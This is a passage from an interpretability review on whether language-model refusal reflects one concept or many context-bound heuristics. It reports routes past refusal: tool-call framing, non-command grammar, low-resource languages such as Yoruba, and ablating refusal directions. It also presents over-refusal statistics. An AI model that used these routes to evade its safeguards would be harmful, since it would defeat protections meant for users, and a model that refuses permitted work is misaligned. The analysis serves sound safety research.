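# Is a Language Model's Refusal Behaviour One Concept or Many Heuristics?

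## What would it mean for refusal to rest on one concept?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train language models further to make chat assistants, and part of that training teaches the model to decline some requests. Refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, whether because the request is dangerous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers test refusal mostly in written conversation, then release the model into settings that look quite different, including software that acts on a user's behalf. How well the tests predict refusal in those settings depends on whether training produced one general notion of what to refuse or a collection of separate cues, each tied to certain words and situations.

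Behaviour alone does not settle whether refusal rests on one concept or many heuristics. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked five models in plain chat to pull a student's full academic history and email it to the user, skipping the normal access procedure. All five refused, including Llama-3.1-70B, which answered "I can't fulfill that request." In another run, Llama-3.1-70B had a student-record tool that it could call by writing a structured command. A terse instruction told it to fetch private details without an authorization note, and it called the tool twice. The two prompts differ in wording, so this comparison proves little by itself. But the team also wrote matched chat and tool versions of every request, and 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompting.

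Such a model may still have a general notion of what to refuse, even if it refuses only in chat. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, list three places where tools could interfere. The model may represent the harm in the request differently, turn the same representation into a different decision, or reach the same decision but fail to express it before making the tool call. Only the first would count directly against a shared concept.

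### Recognising, deciding, wording

The word "refusal" runs together recognising that a request is harmful, deciding to decline, and wording the reply. Experiments can pull these steps apart.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from deciding to refuse by examining harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. They read the model's internal state at two tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether it refused. The researchers then appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly"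 or "No". Pushing the internal state of a harmless request towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it towards refusal mostly left the answer unchanged.

"No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. A reader pointed this out under the team's online summary of the work, and the team conceded that the push may simply elicit refusal words. They left open "whether LLMs actually encode the high-level concept of declining to answer".

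The wording of a refusal can also change while the model still refuses. Gemma-2-9B normally uses phrases like "as a language model" when it declines to reveal its hidden instructions. In a test of only ten prompts, Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, shifted its internal state towards that of dangerous requests. It still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but words like "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens. The mismatch can be greater when models use tools, because a model may refuse in text and still make the harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls it recorded came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe the same mismatch in *Mind the GAP*.

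Many studies measure refusal by counting replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so they infer the decision to refuse from the wording. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a phrase list in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but added a separate check for harmful content because phrase matching cannot detect it.

### Three accounts

On the *unified account*, one internal representation of what should be refused drives a model's refusals in every context. Context here means everything about a request that can vary while its intent stays the same, including wording, language, persona, earlier turns and available tools.

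On the *shared-output account*, separate detectors feed one final stage that produces refusals, just as a building's smoke and gas sensors can be wired to the same bell.

On the *heuristic account*, refusals come from separate, context-bound cues that have little in common before the output. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar account of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which language models use a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules of thumb that together usually give the right answer. They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Disabling the neurons for one rule usually reduced accuracy more on the problems that rule covered than on others. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) raises the possibility that heuristics and exact computation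 coexist in one model, so refusal could likewise combine heuristics with a single concept.

Whether refusal rests on one representation depends partly on how strict the standard is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for the parallel case of beliefs. A candidate representation should be accurate, give the same answer when a sentence changes wording but not meaning, be decodable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. A signal that reversed its sign between topics would fail the third requirement, even if it sat in the same place. Accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence. One earlier method for telling true statements from false ones scored over 80 percent, then fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the statements included negations.

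### The technical terms, in two dimensions

A model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list at each layer. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an *activation*. In Gemma-2-9B, an activation has 3,584 entries. If it had only two, it could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper.

Suppose that in chat two harmful requests land at (5, 3) and (4, 5), and two harmless ones at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The harmful mean is (4.5, 4) and the harmless mean is (0.5, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (4, 3), a *difference-in-means direction*. Its length is 5, so the same direction at length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). It is a *harm direction* because it separates harmful from harmless requests. A *refusal direction* is the mean for requests the model refused minus the mean for requests it answered.

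If the model is now given tools, the harmful requests might land at (1, 3) and (3, 3) and the harmless ones at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The difference of means is then (0, 3), or (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. *Cosine similarity* measures how far two directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries after both are scaled to length 1, which here is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Two random directions with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so 0.6 would be substantial agreement.

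A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the prompt or the response. The simplest kind scores each point by its position along a direction. A chat probe that uses the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives the harmful chat requests scores of 5.8 and 6.2, and the harmless ones 0.8 and 1.2. *AUROC* is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It is 1 here because both harmful requests score higher than both harmless ones, while guessing would give 0.5. On the tool activations, the same probe gives the harmful requests scores of 2.6 and 4.2, and the harmless ones 0 and 3.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75 and the chat probe transfers only partly.

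Probes show that information is present, but researchers have to intervene to test whether the model uses it. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations. Adding (4, 3) to a harmless request at (1, 0) moves it to (5, 3), the position of a harmful one. *Ablation* removes a direction or component. Removing the part along (0.8, 0.6) moves both (5, 3) and (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), so later layers process them identically. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction.

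Finally, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a long list. If its latents pointed along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), it could write (4, 3) as five units of the third alone. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats SAEs as sets of probes without known labels, and the labels that researchers attach afterwards can mislead. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that few latents both respond strongly to patterns in the prompt and strongly affect the reply, so a latent that is active on dangerous requests may have little to do with refusing them.

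Arditi and colleagues computed what they call the refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, this difference mixes harm with refusal. Gupta and colleagues computed separate directions for harm and refusal and found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 between them, so the two are close but not identical.

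### What each account predicts

| Test | Unified account | Shared-output account | Heuristic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a request | Same decision, except near the threshold | Same decision unless the new wording slips past a detector | Decision flips when a cue appears or disappears |
| Changing the context | Refusal rises or falls overall; the ranking of requests holds | Refusal can fail for one kind of harm and hold for another | The ranking of requests changes |
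| Moving a probe to a new context | Works from the middle layers on | Works mainly in late layers | Near guessing until the reply takes shape |
| Comparing directions between contexts | High cosine from the middle layers on | Low cosine at first, high in late layers | Low cosine until the reply takes shape |
| Moving an intervention to a new context | Carries over, early or late | Carries over only at the common stage | Early interventions stay local; late ones may still change the wording |

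Real results seldom fit only one of the two accounts. Joad and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared eleven categories of refusal. The directions differed by category, but an SAE analysis found some latents common to all categories and others specific to each. The different directions are consistent with separate detectors. The shared latents could be a concept, a final stage of processing, or just the vocabulary of refusing.

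### Why a common late signal proves little

A model chooses its next token by multiplying the final activation at the last position by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Refusals begin in a handful of ways, so just before any refusal, whatever triggered it, the activation must contain something that raises the scores of the first tokens of those openings.

Call that component *w*, and let two unrelated triggers contribute *t*₁ and *t*₂. The refusal directions computed in the two contexts are then *t*₁ + *w* and *t*₂ + *w*. Suppose the three components are perpendicular and the triggers have the same length |*t*|. The cosine between the two directions is then |*w*|² / (|*w*|² + |*t*|²). If *w* is twice as long as each trigger, the cosine is 0.8, even though the triggers have nothing in common. A probe can transfer between the contexts by detecting *w*. Steering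 along *w* can produce refusals in both contexts, and ablating it can remove them. These results are consistent with all three accounts. Evidence that refusal rests on one concept has to come from earlier layers or earlier tokens, before the model has begun preparing its output.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusal using questions that the model could not answer rather than harmful ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that predicted upcoming refusals grew steadily more accurate with depth and peaked at the last layer. Three methods of finding the refusal direction gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart (cosines of roughly 0.64 to 0.16). Steering along any of them turned most wrong answers into refusal openings, but only about a third became actual refusals. The rate was the same when Kazei forced the opening words without changing the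 activations. This suggests that the late-layer direction controls little beyond how the reply starts.

Layer-by-layer ablation can help, but its results need careful interpretation. When Khindkar and Povarova disabled SAE latents for harmful content at a middle layer, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 55 percent, while refusal to disclose hidden instructions stayed at 100 percent. At a late layer, the same kind of ablation weakened both kinds of refusal. They conclude that the model has two distinct circuits. But separate detectors feeding one final stage would also produce this pattern, so the result does not exclude the shared-output account. The experiment also used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category.

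Evidence from earlier layers counts for more. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar a quarter to halfway through the network, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. Even so, a probe trained on the knowledge refusals identified the safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, so a high cosine does not guarantee that a probe trained on one kind will work well on the other.

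An upstream probe needs a further test because it may only be detecting telltale words in the prompt, so Kazei counts only the probe's margin over classifiers that are given the question but have no access to the model. That margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was too small to distinguish from noise on the main test.

### When only the threshold moves

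Inconsistent behaviour does not rule out a shared concept either. The harmful chat request at (5, 3) scores 5.8 on the harm direction, so a model that refuses everything above 3 will refuse it. If the threshold is raised to 6, the model will answer, although the activation and the direction have not changed.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people judge faint signals, separates the two quantities as sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to when models act. For refusal, let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *FA* the share of harmless ones. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*), and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)], where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A higher *c* means the model is less willing to refuse. A model that refuses 84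 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of about 0. If a new context lowers those rates to 50 and 2.3 percent, *d′* is still about 2, but *c* rises to about 1. The model now answers about a third of all harmful requests that it previously refused, although it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found roughly this pattern in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, where they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Across 13 models, the kind of system prompt accounted for 29 percent of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8 percent for sensitivity. All 13 were more ready to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed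 answering. The result rests mainly on the ten open models, because the three proprietary ones were tested on only about 30 requests each.

The opening example may be partly a case of this sort. Rodríguez and colleagues trained harm probes on chat activations and tested them on tool activations, and vice versa. AUROC stayed between 0.73 and 0.94. At the same harm score, models needed a stronger signal to refuse with tools than in chat. But the harm directions changed as well as the threshold. The chat and tool directions had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71, and partly different neurons contributed to them.

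A moving threshold does not prove the unified account, since separate detectors could feed one final stage whose threshold moves. It also cannot explain every inconsistency. If only the threshold moves, refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests should rise or fall together. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern wherever attaching an empty picture clearly changed both rates. The requests that flip should also be the ones nearest the threshold. If a model began answering requests it scores as gravely harmful while still refusing ones it scores as mild, a single threshold on a single scale could not explain the change.

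## Does a model decide the same way when a request is reworded?

Rewording is the mildest change of context because it changes a request's words but not its meaning. If the model's decision changes, that counts against the unified account unless the request lies near the model's threshold for refusing. Comparing decisions across wordings is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester needs to know how the answers to related inputs should relate, but not the right answer to any single input. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier uses of this method to test safety behaviour, including a multilingual benchmark with seven such relations.

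Wording can strongly affect refusals even for ordinary questions. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several phrasings of requests for a local doctor, nursing home or other service. In one arm of the study, 31 percent of questions about doctors were refused. The phrasing that asked for a list was never refused, while two phrasings about advice and trust were refused 64 to 84 percent of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Asking whom to trust is arguably a different request from asking for a list, so part of that gap may reflect meaning rather than wording alone.

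### Why a refusal rate cannot show consistency

Suppose researchers write three harmless requests in six wordings each and give all 18 prompts to two models. The first model refuses two wordings of every request. The second refuses all six wordings of one request and answers everything else. Both models refuse 6 of the 18 prompts, but only the second gives the same decision for every wording of a request.

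*Pairwise agreement* separates them. It is the share of pairs of wordings, within a group, that receive the same decision. If a model refuses *r* of *n* wordings, agreement is

*A* = [*r*(*r* − 1) + (*n* − *r*)(*n* − *r* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

For the first model this is (2 + 12)/30, or 7/15, in every group. For the second it is 1.

Agreement also depends on how often a model refuses. If a model refused a random fraction *p* of prompts, its decisions would agree on 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs. At *p* = 1/3 that is 5/9, so the first model is less consistent than random refusal at the same rate. At *p* = 4.65 percent, random refusals would agree on 91 percent of pairs, so a high score means little for a model that seldom refuses. Subtracting the chance level from the observed agreement and dividing by 1 minus the chance level gives −0.2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

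Perfect agreement would not show that the wordings share a concept, because the second model might be refusing in response to a single word that appears in all six. A useful set of paraphrases must include the suspected cue in some wordings and omit it from others.

### How much decisions vary with no rewording at all

Chat models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this on 876 harmful prompts and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is). Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The stability index of a prompt is the share of its 20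 replies with the most common label, so it ranges from about one third to 1.

Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label. The figure was still 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling. Stability varied by topic, with a mean stability index of 0.568 for requests for copyrighted text and 0.990 for requests about self-harm. However, only 15 prompts concerned self-harm, and Larsen sorted prompts into topics by keyword. A single refusal threshold would produce this kind of instability if copyright requests lay near it.

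Models are also inconsistent in refusing harmless prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models thousands of benchmark prompts. When a model refused a benign prompt, the prompt was repeated four more times. Between 2 and 15 percent of these prompts, depending on the model, then drew both a refusal and an answer. The figure rose to between 22 and 35 percent under the most permissive way of handling disputed labels.

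A paraphrase test therefore needs to repeat the original wording as well as vary it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) has a design worth copying, though it studies medical choices rather than refusal. Three models chose between two treatments for a patient whose values the prompt described. When the prompt stayed the same, 3 percent of decisions departed from the model's usual choice. When paraphrases changed between a fifth and all of the words in the description, the figure stayed below 9 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Reversing the patient's values raised it sharply. This last condition is needed because a model that ignored the description would also look consistent across paraphrases.

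Tests of refusal seldom have both controls. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 decided consistently on 87 to 89 percent of the requests, and GPT-5.2 on 75 percent. Larsen's results suggest that some of the inconsistency would have appeared even if Gondil had sent the same words three times.

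### ParaGuard: confusion among paraphrases

The most elaborate attempt to measure consistency under rewording comes from Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They drew 2,000 seed prompts from three collections of harmless prompts that sound risky, and generated five variants of each by swapping words, changing the tone, softening or hardening key terms, or recasting the whole request. A variant had to pass three gates:

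- Its sentence embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a sentence is about, had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the seed's.
- Its overlap with the seed in characters could be at most 0.90, which removed trivial edits.
- A combined risk score from three moderation classifiers had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

The resulting corpus is called ParaGuard, and the published results cover 10,724 prompts. Each model answered at temperature 0 under a fixed safety instruction. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an expression such as "sorry" or "can't".

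For every refused prompt *r*, the method finds the five most similar prompts that the same model answered. It gives each pair of an answered prompt *a* and the refused prompt *r* a confusion score:

*CS*(*a*, *r*) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of aligned tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average over the five pairs is *CI*(*r*), the refused prompt's own confusion index. Three summary figures follow for the set *R* of all refused prompts:

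- Confusion Index: *CI* = (1/|*R*|) Σ *CI*(*r*), the average.
- Confusion Rate: *CR* = the share of refused prompts with *CI*(*r*) ≥ 0.75.
- Confusion Depth: *CD* = the standard deviation of *CI*(*r*).

| Model | Refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
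| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500. But 204 of Mistral's refusals exceeded the confusion threshold and only 2 of Qwen's did. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one has a far less stable boundary than the other.

The hundredfold gap in rates greatly exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores. Mistral's average is 0.737 and Qwen's is 0.670, less than two standard deviations apart. But the threshold of 0.75 is only about a third of a standard deviation above Mistral's average and more than two above Qwen's. If the scores are spread roughly evenly around their averages, a threshold of 0.67 would mark about half of Qwen's refusals as confused. The team chose the threshold and the three weights by searching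 over possible values. The score's components also come from each model's own embeddings and probabilities, which may not have the same scale in Mistral as in Qwen.

A deeper problem is that the score rises as the refused prompt and its answered neighbours become less alike in their tokens and perplexity. A model that refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, which is the clearest possible contradiction, would therefore score low. The neighbours also need not be paraphrases. The paper defines a confusion event as a pair whose similarity exceeds a set level, but the retrieval step takes the five nearest answered prompts from the whole corpus, however far away they are. The second model in the worked example refused all six wordings of one request, so it would have no answered paraphrase. The method would still pair its refusals with other requests and give it a confusion score.

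Prompts from the same group may still differ in meaning. A similarity of 0.60 is a loose standard, since two sentences can share a topic but ask for different things. In the team's breakdown for Mistral 7B, the highest Confusion Rate, 64.3 percent, was among 436 prompts that resemble their seeds on the surface but drift in meaning. The team instead emphasises the contrast between low-risk close paraphrases, at 59.4 percent, and risky-looking ones, at 27.8 percent, but these rates are based on about 32 and 18 refusals. Low-risk paraphrases that shared few characters with their seeds had a rate of 27.3 percent, no higher than the risky-looking ones, so lexical overlap explains the pattern at least as well as risk does.

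Keyword labels add further error. In Jordan's tests, matching on refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, while two other models judging the replies gave 20.9 percent. The keyword rate was higher because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 tends to decline conversationally, so keywords gave a lower rate (7.0 percent) than the judges (11.5 percent). Mistral supposedly refused 499 prompts in ParaGuard, where an error of two percentage points would amount to more than 200 prompts.

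For this question, the study's main limitation is its choice of prompts. The third gate removes prompts the classifiers found plainly safe or plainly dangerous, leaving borderline ones on which even a model with a single concept and a single threshold should decide inconsistently. ParaGuard's grouping of prompts is valuable, but counting how often pairs within each group agree, and comparing that with repeats of the seed, would make better use of it than the confusion scores do.

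### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Researchers can also look for surface cues by writing harmless prompts whose words suggest harm. If a model refuses them, the wording is a plausible cause. Some benchmarks use such prompts to measure over-refusal, one of the eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared.

*XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Some of the safe prompts use homonyms or figurative language, according to Bocconi University, where several of its authors worked. One safe prompt asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. The paper attributed false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models had become too sensitive to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates prompts automatically and defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. This definition includes less obvious cases,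 such as a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them.

Jordan's scores from August 2026 show how much production models have improved. The table gives the share of prompts for which two judge models both classified the reply as a refusal. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of 1,319 prompts, and StrongREJECT is a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
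|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |

These models evidently do not refuse every request that contains a violent word. But the XSTest prompts have been public since 2023, and developers may have trained models on similar ones. A low refusal rate on the safe prompts could therefore just as easily reflect learned exceptions as better understanding.

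The figures for Opus 5 leave out refusals that the model did not write. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or during the reply, and it blocked a further 17.4 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3 percent of StrongREJECT. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused nearly three quarters of what a user would experience as over-refusal by Opus 5. These refusals are not evidence of how the model itself represents harm.

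Among the six models, those that refuse more OR-Bench-Hard prompts generally also refuse more StrongREJECT prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original OR-Bench study found a similar correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. Models that differed only in their refusal thresholds would show the same correlation. A high rate of over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on surface cues, unless the model also fails to refuse harmful requests that lack those cues.

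Weidener and colleagues kept the task constant and varied its subject, instead of rewording a request with the same intent as the usual paraphrase test does. Each of the 47 sets in their benchmark contains requests for the same kind of protein-design work on a benign, a borderline and a high-risk target. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. They measured discrimination with Youden's *J*, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. A high *J* shows that a model responds to something besides the form of the request. It could still be responding to the names of dangerous organisms and toxins, since those names distinguish the prompts in a set.

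### Harmful requests in different grammatical forms

Over-refusal tests only reveal cues that make a model refuse harmless requests. Finding cues that make it comply when it should refuse requires testing it on harmful ones. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewrote 440 harmful requests in 20 ways each, including as questions, in slang and with misspellings, after earlier work had found that models respond differently to commands and questions.

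Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grammar alone in *Mood Matters*. They put 100 harmful requests and 100 similar-sounding harmless ones into eight grammatical forms, and tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts. This share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the form each model handled worst than for plain commands. Counting a single harmful answer in ten attempts makes the figures larger than a user would typically see, but all 16 models showed the effect.

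The models seemed to recognise harmful requests however they were worded. Probes trained only on commands identified these requests with about 70 percent accuracy in every grammatical form. That accuracy is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent, and the probes may have relied on trigger words that stayed the same when the grammar changed. Still, the result suggests that the inconsistency arises in the decision to refuse, after the model has recognised the harm.

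Their counts for one smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, show that the grammatical form of a request changes how readily the model refuses, though it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well in both forms tested. In one form it refused 98 percent of the harmful requests and 30 percent of the harmless ones. In the other it refused 76 and 8 percent. The criterion *c* therefore rises from about −0.8 to 0.35, while sensitivity *d′* falls from 2.6 to 2.1. With only 100 requests of each kind, the drop in sensitivity is within sampling error, but the shift in the criterion is not.

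An intervention supports this reading. In an early layer, the team found an SAE latent labelled as relating to commands and imperative verbs. When they strengthened it, Gemma-2-2B refused every harmful request that it had previously answered when phrased as something other than a command. It also refused 49 to 66 percent of the harmless-sounding requests that it had answered. Strengthening randomly chosen latents by the same amount made it refuse only 18 percent of those harmful requests. Everyday commands alone did not trigger refusals, and when the team weakened the latent, the model still refused most of the harmful commands it had refused before. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the model refuses based on a combination of harmful content and grammatical form.

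That combination doesn't fit neatly with either the unified or the heuristic account. The harm signal carries over between forms, as a shared concept requires, but the request's form, which has no bearing on harm, changes how strong that signal must be before the model refuses. This effect probably comes from the training data. Three open datasets used to train chat models consist disproportionately of commands, and training with more varied grammar reduced the worst-case rate of harmful answers from 85 to 8 percent.

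### Training on reasons and training on stock phrases

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of refusals in training data can produce this sort of dependence. They split a typical refusal into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow it. They took models with no earlier chat training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests. The harmful requests were the same each time, but the replies to them contained only the phrase, only the reasons, or both.

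| Model and training replies | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase only | 52% | 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | 29% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 61% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, phrase only | 44% | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, reasons only | 25% | 23% | 4% | 6% |
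| Mistral-7B, both | 51% | 45% | 1% | 0% |

OKTest is another set of safe prompts that sound harmful, and the last two columns come from sets of openly harmful requests. The false refusals include evasive and partial answers. Training on reasons alone cut false refusals by roughly a third to a half compared with training on both parts. Safety fell by four to six percentage points on MaliciousInstruct, but it did not fall on four benchmarks of adversarially phrased requests. The average share of harmful answers on those four was 20 percent with reasons alone and 21 percent with both parts for Llama, and 15 and 16 percent for Mistral.

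Llama separates harmful requests from harmless ones better after being trained on reasons, and a higher threshold for refusing cannot explain the improvement. Its false refusals on XSTest fell from 61 to 29 percent while it continued to refuse 98 percent of AdvBench, which raises *d′*, a measure of how well it separates the two kinds of request, from about 1.8 to 2.6. With the less favourable figures from MaliciousInstruct, *d′* still reaches 2.1.

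Kim and Kim also examined which words in a prompt mattered by blanking out one word at a time and measuring the effect on the model's uncertainty about its first token. After training on reasons alone, the influential words were meaningful ones in 78 of 79 safe XSTest prompts. After training on both parts, they were meaningful in only 7 prompts, risky-sounding in 48, and carried little meaning in 24.

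In a further experiment, they attached the stock phrase only to training replies whose request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. The share answered fell from 88 to 72 percent for "shoot" and from 64 to 52 percent for "steal". The largest drop was for "money", from 60 to 36 percent, but most of it did not depend on "money" being the chosen word. The share also fell to 42 percent when any of the other four words was chosen. With 50 questions per word, the remaining difference is three questions.

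The phrase does not have to express refusal. When every reply to a harmful request opened with "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reasons, false refusals on XSTest were still 56 percent. Using fifteen different refusal phrases instead of one lowered them to 45 percent. The model seems to easily associate a fixed opening with a few words in the prompt, whatever the opening says. Models that judge other models' replies can learn a related shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety classifiers sometimes treat the language of refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless.

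The fine-tuned models were trained on the same harmful requests, but the replies paired with those requests determined whether a model reacted to isolated words or responded to more of the sentence. Dependence on particular words is therefore not inevitable. These models are small and learned to refuse from only 256 examples, so we cannot infer from them how much today's production models depend on particular words.

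## Does refusal stay the same across languages, personas and earlier turns?

Translating a request replaces its words but keeps its meaning, so a model that refuses only because of certain English words should stop refusing. But chat models mostly keep refusing in widely used languages, though in languages with little text online they answer many requests they refuse in English.

### Refusal rates by language

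In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and measured the share each model answered. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9 percent in English, 2.4 percent in Spanish, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4 percent in English and 56.6 percent in Yoruba.

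Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, built a benchmark of 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, each request paired with a harmless twin of similar structure. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available:

- Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
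- Tier 4: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

Every request appears as a plain translation and in three altered forms, one of which mixes two languages. For each model, the table shows the share of language-form combinations in which it mostly refused.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

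With plain translations, Llama answered about 8 percent of harmful requests in tier 1 and more than 70 percent in tiers 3 and 4. For Aya in tier 4, the paper describes 95 percent of the combinations as mostly compliant but puts the average for plain translations at about 35 percent, and these results are hard to reconcile.

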